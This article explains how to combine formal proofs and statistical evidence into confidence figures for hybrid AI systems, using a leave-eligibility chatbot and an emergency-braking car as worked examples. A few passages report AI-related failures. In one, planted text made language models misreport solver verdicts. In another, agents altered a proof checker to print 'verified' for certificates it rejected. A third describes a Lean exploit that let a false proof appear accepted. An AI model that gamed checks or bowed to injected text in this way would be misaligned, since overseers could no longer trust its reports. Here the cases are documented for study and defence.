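# Quantifying confidence in AI systems that combine proven and statistical components

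## What a proof does and does not cover in a system that also learns

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program or design meets a precise written specification. In machine learning, nobody writes down what a neural network should do with every possible input, and people find out how well it works mostly by measuring it on data. Many AI systems are now hybrid pipelines, in which learned components and proved or logic-based components pass results to each other. For example, a language model may turn a question into logic for a theorem prover, or a neural network may estimate a distance from camera images and send it to a controller that engineers have proved correct.

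A proof about one part of a hybrid pipeline does not give a confidence figure for the whole. Developers usually argue for safety in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has some property. Each line of evidence, such as a proof or a series of tests, is called an argument leg. The top-level claim tends to be a yes-or-no statement, such as that deploying the system poses no unacceptable risk. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that developers often cannot make such a statement unequivocally. They then have to say how confident they are, and for a hybrid pipeline that figure has to draw on both proofs and measurements.

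### A chatbot that answers from written rules

Suppose a company's handbook grants parental leave to full-time employees with more than twelve months' service. An employee tells the company's chatbot that she joined fourteen months ago, works full time and wants to take leave. A language model could answer directly, with no guarantee that the answer follows from the handbook. Alternatively, the chatbot could use a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) describes how one such research system, Logic-LM, translates the problem into symbols, runs the solver and interprets the result.

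The translation is a formalization, which turns a requirement, a rule or a piece of the world into a formal statement that a proof can be about. Here the handbook rule becomes

`isFullTime and tenureMonths > 12 → eligibleForParentalLeave`

and the message becomes `isFullTime = true` and `tenureMonths = 14`. The solver searches for a case in which the rule and the facts hold but the employee is not eligible. No such case exists, so eligibility follows. Amazon sells a product on this plan, Automated Reasoning checks, which *VERAFI* (2025) cites as a practical deployment of the method. The guide from Amazon's cloud division, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, shows rules in the same form, for instance that full-time status implies eligibility for benefits.

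What the solver has proved is narrow:

> If the encoded rules and the encoded facts are true, then the employee is eligible.

The employee cares about a wider statement, and the wider statement has more conditions. The words in brackets give the support for each part.

The proof shows that the handbook entitles the employee to leave, provided four assumptions hold: the encoded rules mean what the handbook means, the encoded facts mean what she wrote, what she wrote is true, and the chatbot's reply repeats the solver's result. The evidence for the first assumption comes from human review and test questions, while the evidence for the other three comes only from data.

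A formalization is faithful when it means what its author intended. People can review the encoded rule before the chatbot goes live. The encoded facts are harder to check, because the language model produces new ones for every message and developers know its accuracy only from samples. If the employee spent three of her fourteen months on unpaid leave, her length of service depends on whether the handbook's author meant to count that leave, and someone has to specify this in the description of `tenureMonths`. AWS ranks such descriptions as the most important factor in translation accuracy.

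As a safeguard, the product labels translations "ambiguous" instead of giving a verdict when they fall below a chosen confidence threshold, according to AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*. Above the threshold, a "valid" finding means that the claims are "definitively true and logically implied by the premises", in the words of AWS's *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningValidFinding*. A solver can establish that the premises imply the claims, but showing that the claims are true also requires a faithful translation and true premises, which a proof does not provide.

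### A car that brakes by itself

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines proofs and tests into one guarantee, and uses automatic emergency braking as an example. A perception system estimates the distance to the car in front, a controller turns the estimate into a signal, and an actuator accelerates or brakes the car. Each component has a contract that states its assumptions and what it guarantees when they hold. The perception system must estimate the distance to within a given error. The controller must signal full braking when the estimate falls below a danger threshold for the current speed, and the actuator must then slow the car by a given amount.

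Round numbers show how the contracts fit together. Let a learned camera system supply the estimate, and let the car approach a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second. Full braking slows it by 8 metres per second every second, and it must stop at least 2 metres short. The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration: 400 / 16 = 25 metres. If the estimate can be wrong by up to 1.5 metres, the controller needs a threshold of 25 + 2 + 1.5 = 28.5 metres. When the estimate falls to 28.5, the true distance is at least 27, the car uses 25 of those, and 2 remain. Leaving aside the delay before the brakes bite, the whole guarantee reads:

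The car provably stops at least 2 metres short of the obstacle if four conditions hold. One is proved from the controller's code: it brakes fully whenever the estimated distance is 28.5 metres or less. Only data support the other three: the estimate is always within 1.5 metres of the truth, full braking achieves the stated deceleration, and the obstacle stands still and comes into view from more than 30 metres away.

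Suppose low sun causes the camera system to report 28.5 metres when the true distance is 24.5. The controller brakes exactly as proven, but the car needs 25 metres to stop and hits the obstacle. On a wet road where full braking slows the car by only 6 metres per second each second, stopping takes about 33 metres, and the car crashes even if the distance estimate is perfect. Neither crash contradicts the proof, because in each case one of its assumptions was false.

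Some developers publish their guarantees in this conditional form. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a checker that sits between a language-model agent and its tools and blocks any action that a formal policy forbids. They proved that the checker applies the policy correctly. Their guarantee holds only if the checker's observations faithfully reflect the real state of the environment and every consequential action passes through the checker. It also covers only compliance with the policy, which a language model helped to draft and people reviewed and corrected by hand.

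### Failures, chances and doubts

To put numbers on such conditions, reliability researchers start with the demand, which is one occasion when the system must act, such as one message to the chatbot or one braking event. The probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the chance that the system fails on a randomly chosen demand from real use. For example, the software-based protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant had to have a pfd no higher than one in a thousand (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012, *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*).

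The pfd depends on the operational profile, the probability distribution of the demands met in real use. A braking system might fail on one in 100 demands in snow and on one in 100,000 otherwise. If a fifth of all demands come in snow, its pfd is about 0.002. If one in a thousand does, its pfd is about 0.00002, a hundred times lower for the same car and software. Testers who sample the wrong mixture of weather therefore measure the wrong pfd. The proof about the controller covers every input, so it holds under both profiles. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, list this as one advantage of arguing that software has no faults, because the claim carries over to any new use with the same range of demands and the same required responses.

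Testers also need an oracle, a way to decide whether a test result is right. In a braking simulation, the oracle can be a measurement of the remaining gap. For the chatbot, someone who knows the handbook has to judge each answer, and two such people may disagree. If the oracle has the same mistake as the encoded rule, it will pass every wrong answer that the mistake causes.

Littlewood and Rushby use "perfection" to mean never failing in operation, however long the system runs. They distinguish it from correctness, which people judge against detailed requirements that may themselves be wrong. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) give the example of a program that should sort a list, with a specification that requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets that specification, and a verifier will accept the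 proof because its inputs do not include the original request to sort the list. Strigini and Povyakalo observe that a subcontractor may wish to show only that its software satisfies the written specification, whether or not the specification is right.

Littlewood and Rushby distinguish uncertainty "in the world", which statisticians call aleatory, from uncertainty "about the world", or epistemic uncertainty. The next toss of a fair coin is aleatory, because nobody can predict it however well they know the coin. Whether the coin is fair is epistemic, and many tosses will gradually settle it. A camera system's occasional misjudgments of distance are aleatory. Whether the encoded leave rule matches the handbook is epistemic, because it either matches or does not, and the company may not know which. An assessor's confidence in a claim is the probability the assessor gives to its being true, and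 doubt is one minus that probability.

Confusing a system's pfd with doubt about its perfection leads to bad arithmetic. A system with a pfd of 5% has a more than 99% chance of failing at least once in 100 independent demands. An assessor with 5% doubt that a system is perfect thinks there is at most a 5% chance that it will ever fail. But if the doubt turns out to be justified, the system may fail repeatedly on the same kind of case. A wrongly encoded leave rule, for example, gives a wrong answer every month to every employee whose case the mistake affects.

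Vin and colleagues imagine a regulator requiring the braking car to stay at least x metres from the car in front in at least y% of cases, with z confidence. Here y describes chance in the world, and z describes uncertainty about that chance. When z comes from a statistical test, though, it accounts only for random variation in the sample. An assessor's confidence must also allow for the possibility that the simulator misrepresents the road or that the specification sets the wrong requirement.

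### Why the statement now matters more than the proof

For a long time, writing the proof itself took the most work. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 work-years and ran to about 500,000 lines. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI generated its 13 million lines in 11 days. AI-written proofs can be longer than necessary, and Hales mentions one of about 500,000 lines that was later cut to 200,000. Line counts therefore somewhat overstate what AI has produced, but the human labour required has still fallen enormously.

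A computer can check those lines, but it cannot check that the theorem at the top is the one people wanted. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, argues that the first question to ask of any Lean proof is whether the formal statement matches the informal one. The post shows a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It also reports that of 290 theorems OpenAI had released with Lean code, around 38 came with code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that the code did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily have assumed so.

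The faulty Fermat statement would have come to light quickly, since nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system. A statement that is true but too weak, such as the sorting specification, can't be caught this way. Mathematicians therefore take some reassurance from the success of a hard proof. Xena discusses a recent AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement rests on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions that no one is known to have checked carefully. The post argues that the proof's existence is by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. Engineers can take less reassurance from a successful proof, because a weak safety requirement is often easy to prove.

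### The Riemann hypothesis and the braking car

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). No one could have read the proof in a day, but the communities could rely on the statement, which is short: every zero of the Riemann zeta function, apart from the negative even integers, has real part one half.

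That statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the work behind it more than a year earlier, so nobody had tailored it to this proof. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement, and several proof checkers accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, compared the library files with the official copies byte for byte and found that the result depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran separate checks and published an explanation of why the formal theorems match what mathematicians mean by them. Very little doubt remains, and none of it concerns data, because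 the zeta function doesn't depend on sensor readings or change over time.

"The car brakes safely" has none of these advantages. Littlewood and Rushby warn that the detailed requirements for a subsystem are often wrong, and here even the broad ones are open to dispute. The regulator has to choose x, y and z. Someone must decide whether a cyclist or a fallen ladder counts as "the car in front", and which roads and weather make up the "cases". The proof also uses a symbolic picture of the road. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) stress in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that sensor noise and perception errors inevitably carry over into such pictures. In their view, even a formally verified property of a model gives practical assurance only when engineers connect it to the surrounding system's requirements.

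Those requirements can be too weak in the same way as the sorting specification. A car that brakes to a halt on a motorway when the road ahead is clear never comes within x metres of the car in front, so it meets the regulator's standard while endangering the driver behind. The standard also needs a clause against needless braking, and somebody has to decide how much is too much. No library has a vetted definition of that limit like the one Mathlib has for the zeta function.

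## Stating the claim and listing the ways it can fail

An assessment starts by fixing exactly what the assessor claims. "The leave chatbot is reliable" won't do, because two people could read the same records and disagree about whether it was. For the parental-leave chatbot, a usable claim reads:

> When an employee asks whether the handbook in force that day entitles her to parental leave, the chance that the chatbot gives the wrong yes or no is at most 3%, over the questions that employees send in 2027.

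The words "in force that day" make an outdated rule count as a failure, even if it was encoded faithfully at the time. "The wrong yes or no" excludes replies in which the chatbot declines to answer. The company therefore needs a second claim about how often the chatbot may decline. Otherwise, a chatbot that labels every question ambiguous would pass.

The claim also has to define a demand, which here is one question. If the company counted messages instead, and an employee typically sent three to settle one question, a 1% chance of error per message would mean about a 3% chance per question. The operational profile has to reflect the questions employees actually ask. Employees with ten years' service rarely ask whether they have passed twelve months, so borderline cases probably make up a larger share of the questions than of the staff. Testers who drew their cases from the personnel list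 would include too few borderline cases.

### Wrong answers behind an accepted proof

Next, the assessor lists every event that could make the answer wrong even though the checker has accepted the proof. Four kinds of event cover both the chatbot and the braking car.

| Event | Chatbot | Braking car |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful formalization | The encoded rule says "twelve months or more" where the handbook says "more than twelve", or the language model encodes the wrong length of service from a message | The contract measures the gap from the camera, which sits behind the front bumper |
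| Inputs outside the proof's assumptions | The employee misremembers her starting date | The road is wet, or the distance estimate is 4 metres off |
| Faulty proof checker or toolchain | The solver overlooks a case in which the rule and facts hold but she is not eligible | A compiler turns the proven controller code into faulty machine code |
| Output misread or misreported | The solver finds her eligible and the reply says she is not | The actuator reads the braking signal in the wrong units |

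The criteria the Lean and Mathlib communities used to accept the Riemann proof cover every row except the second, which does not arise in pure mathematics.

No verifier can detect the first event by itself. Amster and colleagues used 182 pairs, each containing a written requirement and a formal contract that were made to disagree, and the verifier accepted the code every time. Software can sometimes detect the second event. Zheng and colleagues recommend that a perception component report "unknown" when its operating assumptions fail, so that later components don't treat a doubtful estimate as a fact.

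Some errors fit more than one row, and it doesn't matter which row the assessor chooses. But if the assessor leaves an event out, the figure for the whole system will be too low.

### Adding up the chances

If none of the four events occurs on a demand, the encoded rules and facts mean what people intended, the facts are true, the verdict follows from the rules and facts, and the reply repeats the verdict. The reply must then be right. Every wrong reply therefore involves at least one of the events, so the chance of a wrong reply cannot exceed the chance that at least one of them occurs.

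For two events, the chance that at least one occurs equals the sum of their chances minus the chance that both occur. Skipping the subtraction can only make the result larger. Repeating this step for the remaining events gives the basic bound:

P(wrong answer) ≤ P(unfaithful formalization) + P(inputs outside assumptions) + P(faulty toolchain) + P(misreported output)

Mathematicians call this the union bound. It holds whether or not the events are independent, which is useful because they often aren't. For example, a confusingly worded message may lead a language model both to encode the wrong facts and to write a misleading reply.

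The true chance of failure is usually lower than the sum. When two events occur on the same demand, the sum counts that demand twice. Two errors can also cancel out. If the model encodes the opposite of a yes-or-no question and then reverses the verdict in its reply, the employee gets the right answer. Most importantly, many errors do no harm on most demands. If the rule is wrongly encoded as "twelve months or more", only employees with exactly twelve months' service get a wrong answer. If they send one question in 200, the chatbot is wrong on 0.5% of demands, while the bound counts it as wrong on all of them.

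*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports a similar error in security software that AI agents wrote and verified. A routine for FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, always packed two bits into each coefficient. This is right for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones. The prover accepted the routine, and it passed the standard tests for the smallest version. Only tests of the larger versions exposed the error.

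An assessor who knew what share of demands an error would affect could multiply the doubt by that share. But the doubt concerns errors that nobody has found, so the bound assumes an error would affect every demand. In *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, Huang and Deng define failure more narrowly, counting a formalization as faithful if the solver reaches the same verdict on it as on the intended formula, whatever else differs. This gives a tighter bound, but the evidence is harder to collect because a reviewer has to compare verdicts case by case instead of comparing the encoded rule with the handbook once.

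### What the solver adds to the chatbot

To illustrate the bound with invented numbers, suppose the company has 2% doubt that the encoded rules match the handbook, and the language model mistranslates 1% of requests. In one version of the chatbot, a language model also reasons from the encoded rules and facts, and makes a mistake 5% of the time. In the other, a solver does the reasoning. For now, assume that the employees' statements are always true, the solver has no bugs and the replies are accurate.

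| Source of error (invented numbers) | Language model reasons | Solver reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about the encoded rules | 2% | 2% |
| Mistranslated requests | 1% | 1% |
| Reasoning errors | 5% | 0% |
| Bound on the chance of a wrong answer | 8% | 3% |

The proof removes the 5% but not the other 3%. A better prover cannot lower that figure, because no reasoning errors remain. Even if the solver erred once in a million questions, a flawless one would only lower the bound from 3.0001% to 3%. Halving the rate of mistranslation would lower it from 3% to 2.5%, and a review that halved the doubt about the rules would lower it from 3% to 2%.

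### Errors made once and errors made afresh

The 2% chance that the encoded rules are wrong and the 1% chance of mistranslating a question affect the chatbot's answers differently. Suppose employees send 10,000 questions a year. If mistranslations occur independently, the company can expect about 100 of them, and almost certainly between 70 and 130. The encoded rules, however, are the same for every question. There is a 98% chance that they match the handbook and cause no wrong answers. If they don't match, and the mistake affects 30% of questions, it causes 3,000 wrong answers a year until someone notices. The average over both possibilities is 60 wrong answers a year, but the actual number will be either zero or about 3,000.

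Longer use therefore averages out the luck in translation, but not the doubt about the rules. If people graded 2,000 translated requests, they would learn the translation error rate to within about half a percentage point, but not whether the rule is right. To check that, they would have to compare the rule with the handbook or with answers that come from the handbook.

The company can report its result in two ways. It can say that the next answer has at most a 3% chance of being wrong, which combines the two kinds of uncertainty. Or it can say, with 98% confidence, that the chatbot's pfd is at most 1%. In the second form, adding the solver lowers the upper bound on the pfd from 6% to 1% and leaves the confidence at 98%.

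The second form is more informative when many people depend on the same formalization. If a carmaker installs the same wrong braking contract in a million cars, they all have the fault at once. A fleet with an average failure rate of 3%, and a 2% chance that all its cars share a fault, has a different risk from a fleet whose cars each fail independently 3% of the time.

Some errors fall between the two kinds. A solver bug is present on every demand but may cause a wrong verdict only for rare formulas. A language model may mistranslate a phrase such as "since last spring" every time it occurs. Such errors still have a rate over randomly chosen demands, but the wrong answers cluster, and employees who use a mistranslated phrase get them repeatedly.

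### Where researchers found faults in verified software

The worked example set three of the failure probabilities to zero. In real software with machine-checked proofs, a large share of known faults have come from those three sources.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified research prototypes that keep copies of data on several servers. None of the bugs were in the protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate, although the researchers searched for protocol bugs for more than eight months. Such protocols are notoriously hard to get right, and users of four unverified systems reported 12 protocol bugs in one year.

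Eleven of the 16 bugs were in or around the thin layer of code that connects the proven part to the network and the disk. One server, for instance, treated a single network read as a whole request, and crashed when only part of the request had arrived. In the terms of the list above, the proof's assumptions were false. Two more bugs were in specifications and three were in the verification tools. One of these tools used a program that read the verifier's report only up to the error count, and so missed a later line recording that the prover had crashed. Whenever the prover crashed, the tool would therefore pass any program, even one that asserted something false.

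These counts show where to look for faults but are not probabilities of failure. One of the eleven bugs appeared only when a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, which might never happen in ordinary use. Fonseca and colleagues also concentrated on source code and specifications, so they may have missed faults elsewhere.

One explanation for the clean record of the proven parts is that such a part can fail only if the code contains a bug and the specification or the verifier contains an error that hides it. Multiplying the probabilities of these two mistakes can underestimate the risk, because they can have a common cause. *SafeJIT* (2026), which describes a verified engine that turns programs into machine code as they run, reports two bugs that survived the proof for a while. The AI agent that wrote the code had made an optimistic assumption, and the hardware model used in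 the proof contained the same one. The union bound is safe in such cases because it adds the probabilities of failure and doesn't assume that the failures are independent.

Later studies mostly agree with the 2017 one about where faults lie. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reports no problems in the verified parts of CompCert, a C compiler. Most of its bugs were in the last, unverified step, which expands and prints the machine instructions. In 2026 a programmer had an AI agent repeatedly test lean-zip, a verified file-compression program, on malformed input. According to kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the verified code. They did reveal a memory error in the Lean runtime, which every Lean program relies on, and a crash in an unverified part of lean-zip that reads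 archive files.

Specifications have a worse record than proofs. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) found bugs in the specifications of C code that Amazon's cloud division had verified, and some of those bugs had gone unnoticed for years. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries, nine in unverified code and four in the verified specifications and proofs. One of the nine, a byte-order mistake, caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal.

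Bhargavan (2026), a developer of one of these libraries, libcrux, wrote in February in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that nobody had yet found a bug in its verified code. Kobeissi's paper, last revised in June, contradicts this. Bhargavan also reports that the developers of an older library, HACL\*, had to correct a specification twice in nine years, and that users more often found bugs in its unverified C code, which came to only 1,800 lines, compared with 245,000 lines of verified source. The two accounts differ on how far to trust the verified part, but both place most of the faults outside it.

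Sometimes nobody has specified the property that matters. The agents in *The Prover Is the Judge* also wrote software for SSH, a protocol for secure connections between computers, and swapped two fields in the formula for the encryption keys. The prover accepted all the code and the connection seemed to start normally, but the first encrypted packet failed against OpenSSH, an independent program. The prover discharged 49,280 proof obligations across the whole collection, but for most modules these ruled out crashes and similar errors without showing that the software computed the right thing.

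### When the checker is wrong

Faults in provers and solvers are rarer than faults around them, but they exist. Researchers have tested verification tools by fuzzing, which means feeding them large amounts of automatically generated input. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports fifty bugs found and fixed in Frama-C, a tool for analysing C programs, and errors in commercial tools that chip designers rely on before they approve a design.

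A solver's report that no counterexample exists is particularly hard to check, because there is no counterexample to inspect. The leave chatbot depends on this kind of report. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes how AI agents built small verified checkers for the certificates, or written justifications, that solvers can attach to such reports. In the process, the agents found soundness defects, which let a false result pass, in three existing proof checkers and five solvers.

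The new checkers also needed testing. The agents altered one to print "verified" for every certificate it rejected, and the altered program still passed verification because the proof did not cover the printing of the verdict. Philipp extended the proof to cover this step, and the altered program then failed verification.

Lean has had a similar problem. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed a few lines that Lean appeared to accept as a proof of the theorem. The lines exploited a mismatch between Lean's logical definition of a text operation and the compiled code for it, which made it possible to prove a contradiction, and therefore any statement. The fault was not in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step. Someone who looked only at the blue checkmarks would have missed that the proof relied on an extra assumption,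 but a command that lists a proof's axioms revealed it.

*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that researchers found bugs in Lean's kernel and in other Lean checkers in 2026, as AI models became good at looking for them. The community responded with more independent checkers, 36 by December, and with checkers that have their own correctness proofs.

### Putting the verdict into words

The chatbot's last step, reporting the solver's verdict, can produce a wrong answer even when every earlier step is correct. Huang and Deng gave five small open models a formula and the solver's correct verdict, and had each model report the result. Without interference, four of the models always reported it correctly, while Llama-3.1-8B reversed 4 of 240 verdicts (1.7%). When the input included planted text in favor of the opposite answer, all five models gave the wrong conclusion in many cases, sometimes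 after restating the verdict correctly.

The formulas in the experiment were abstract, so the 1.7% may not carry over to questions about leave. If it did, it would raise the bound in the worked example from 3% to 4.7%, adding more than the mistranslated requests do. Even 240 trials without a reversed verdict would not rule out a problem, since a model that reverses 1% of verdicts has about a 9% chance of producing that result.

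*Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* recommends using ordinary code instead of the language model to turn the verdict into the answer. This works for any question whose answer follows directly from the verdict, such as whether an employee is eligible, but not for a request to explain what she should do next. It also replaces an error the model could make on any demand with one a programmer could make once, when writing the code. For example, the leave chatbot's solver returns "unsatisfiable" when the employee is eligible, because it has searched for a counterexample and found none. A programmer who reads "unsatisfiable" as "no" will make every answer wrong, but the first test question with a known answer will expose the mistake.

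## Checking that the formalization means what was intended

The 2% doubt about the leave chatbot's encoded rules was an invented number. A real one is hard to get because no program can compare a formula with what somebody had in mind. Researchers instead test a checking method on pairs of written requirements and formulas that they already know to match or not, and count how often the method gets the answer right. A company can then run the same method on its own rules and use the method's error rates to calculate how much doubt remains about a rule that passes.

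### Reading a formula back without the requirement

The simplest check is to give a language model both the requirement and the formula and ask whether they agree. Amster and colleagues point out that the requirement biases this check, since a model that has just read "sort a list" is primed to interpret the formula as describing sorting. Their tool, claimcheck, therefore splits the work between two models. The first receives only the formula and describes its guarantees in plain English. The second receives the requirement and that description, but not the formula, and judges whether they mean the same thing.

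One requirement in their tests asks for a program that removes the front element of an array. In the accompanying contract, the result equals `a[0..a.Length - 1]`, which looks about right. The first model, which isn't told what the program is for, describes the result as containing all elements except the last. Comparing that description with "removes the front element" makes the mistake plain. If the leave rule were wrongly encoded as "twelve months or more", the description would read "at least twelve months", and the second model would only have to detect the mismatch with "more than twelve" in the handbook.

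The benchmark for this tool has 3,234 rows, each with a requirement, a formal statement and a label for whether the two match. Of these, 362 are contracts in Dafny, a language for programs with machine-checked guarantees. The rest are competition mathematics problems in three proof assistants: 1,296 in Lean, 920 in Isabelle and 656 in Rocq. The mismatched rows were made by altering correct pairs, for instance by changing a constant, adding a restriction or negating the whole statement. The mismatched Dafny rows are the 182 contracts that the verifier accepted every time.

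Amster and colleagues added 1,029 rewrites that change a formula's text but not its meaning, such as merging two conditions into one with "and". Without these, every edited formula would be unfaithful, and a checker could score well just by detecting edits. In Dafny and Lean, a prover confirmed that each rewrite preserved the meaning. In Isabelle and Rocq, each kind of rewrite follows a law of logic that holds for any statement.

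Their main measure is macro recall, the average of the share of faithful rows that a checker accepts and the share of unfaithful rows that it catches. Claimcheck scored between 87.9% and 93.1% across the four languages, while a single call to a model that saw both texts scored between 79.6% and 84.0%. Part of the difference came from Claimcheck's prompts, which list harmless rewrites and typical mismatches. A single call with the same list scored between 83.0% and 88.9%.

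Hiding the requirement from the first model also helped. When that model could see it, claimcheck caught 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points fewer of the unfaithful rows, as one would expect if the descriptions had begun to echo the requirement. Stronger models may need this precaution less. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 91.4% to 94.8% in a single call, and adding the description changed the score by less than a point once the model had the list, although the judging model could also see the formula in that test.

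### From catch rates to doubt

Bayes' rule turns these percentages into doubt. Let d be the doubt before the check, m the share of unfaithful formulas that the checker wrongly accepts, and a the share of faithful formulas that it accepts. Then

doubt after acceptance = d × m / (d × m + (1 − d) × a)

Suppose a language model encodes 1,000 rules, 100 of them unfaithfully, so d is 10%. With the error rates measured on the Lean rows, the two best methods compare as follows.

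| | claimcheck | Single call with the same list |
|---|---|---|
| Macro recall | 87.9% | 83.2% |
| Unfaithful rules caught | 88.4% | 95.9% |
| Faithful rules accepted | 87.4% | 70.5% |
| Unfaithful rules that slip through, of 100 | about 12 | about 4 |
| Rules rejected, of 1,000 | about 200 | about 360 |
| Doubt about an accepted rule | 1.5% | 0.6% |

The single call has a lower macro recall than claimcheck but leaves less than half as much doubt about the formulas it accepts. Macro recall gives equal weight to rejecting a good formula and accepting a wrong one, but only accepted formulas reach the chatbot, while a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time. Confidence in the accepted formulas is better compared using m divided by a, which is 0.13 for claimcheck and 0.06 for the single call. A company with twenty rules should probably choose the single call and review the extra rejections by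 hand, but one with twenty thousand rules might not be able to review them all.

The ranking does not hold for every language. On the Dafny rows, claimcheck did better on both counts, and the same 10% doubt would fall to 0.7% with claimcheck and 1.0% with the single call. But claimcheck missed ten of the 182 unfaithful contracts and the single call missed fourteen, too small a difference to rank them. The Lean comparison is more reliable, with roughly 77 misses against 27 among 665 unfaithful rows.

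These figures apply to one rule at a time. If a handbook has twenty rules and 1.5% doubt remains about each, the sum bound allows up to a 30% chance that at least one is wrong. To have at most 2% doubt about the whole handbook, the company needs to reduce the doubt to about 0.1% per rule.

The calculation also assumes that a rejected rule goes to a person. Suppose instead that a language model rewrites each rejected rule until the checker accepts it, and that a tenth of the handbook's sentences lead the model to make the same mistake every time. The checker could miss the mistake on any attempt, so eventually every rule passes, and the chance that an accepted rule is wrong returns to 10%.

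### Bringing in a solver

Claimcheck uses a language model for the final comparison. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) uses a solver for this step. A model translates a rule into a formula, the formula back into English, and that English into a second formula. The solver then searches for a case where the two formulas differ. If it finds one, a model diagnoses which translation went wrong, and the system repairs it and tries again.

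The solver reliably determines whether the two formulas match, but it doesn't compare either one with the original sentence. Suppose the first translation wrongly encodes the leave rule as "twelve months or more". The English version is then "at least twelve months", the second formula encodes the same condition, and the solver confirms that the formulas match. An error in the first translation passes the check whenever the later translations are accurate. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that an omission can survive in this way.

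Agreement is still somewhat informative, probably because a rule with nested conditions or exceptions tends to cause errors at several steps. In a test on 227 rules from the Texas codes on transport and on parks and wildlife, the formulas matched for 45% to 67% of the rules before any repair, depending on the model and the code. When each model diagnosed its own errors, repair raised the match rate to between 79% and 86%. A separate text-comparison program then compared each original rule with its English back-translation. The program found serious disagreement in about 16% of the rules that had passed, and 1.4 to 2.5 times as often in those that had failed.

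That program makes mistakes, so one of the researchers also judged 25 formulas without knowing the solver's verdict. One of the 14 that had passed and three of the 11 that had failed were not fully faithful, and all four had only a detail wrong. This gives an estimate of about 7% for the chance that a formula that passes is not fully faithful, but with so few cases the true figure could be well under 1% or as high as a third. The other eight formulas that failed were faithful, but a later translation had changed their meaning.

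Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, test a formal statement by checking what follows from it. A model reads the English requirement and writes probes, which are statements that should or should not follow from it. For the leave rule, one probe might be that a full-time employee with thirteen months' service is eligible, and another that an employee with exactly twelve is not. Lean then tries to derive each probe from the formal version. To find probes that expose errors, the system introduces an error into the English sentence, for example by dropping a condition, and asks a model for consequences that hold for only one of the two versions.

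In a test with errors planted in Lean statements, the probes caught 89.6% of the unfaithful statements and wrongly rejected 3.0% of the faithful ones. A model that compared the two texts directly caught 63.3% at the same false alarm rate. If a statement had a 10% chance of being unfaithful, passing the probes would lower that chance to 1.2%, while passing the direct comparison would lower it to 4.0%. The test favors the probes because they target the same four kinds of error that the researchers planted. The results come from a workshop paper whose benchmark table adds up to 2,132 pairs instead of the stated 2,183, so the decimals deserve some caution.

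The method also has a logical problem when the statements are theorems, because any two provable statements imply each other and are therefore equivalent by the paper's definition. One of the paper's examples is the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum, which means that there is a point x where the function is at least as high as at every point y. In a faulty version, for every y there is some x where the function is at least as high, which is trivially true because x can be y itself. Both versions are provable, so the definition makes them equivalent. The method can distinguish them only because Lean is limited to 30 seconds for each probe and so finds only the easier derivations. The leave rule does not have this problem, because its condition is true of some employees and false of others.

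### Planted mistakes and natural ones

All the catch rates above come from errors that researchers planted, and language models may make different ones. In the claimcheck benchmark, 92% of the unfaithful Isabelle rows and 83% of the unfaithful Rocq rows state the opposite of the requirement, which Amster and colleagues call the easiest defect to catch. A language model that encodes a handbook rule is more likely to leave out an exception than to reverse the rule.

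They also cite earlier work on errors that nobody planted. Bursuc and colleagues read the specifications in a benchmark for verified programs and found about a tenth of them too weak and another sixth badly translated. Agarwal and colleagues found that a model acting as judge missed a quarter of the specifications that proved faulty when run. Yu and colleagues compared back-translation with direct comparison on Lean statements written by models and labelled by people. Back-translation did worse, scoring 0.65 against 0.85 on a combined measure of accuracy.

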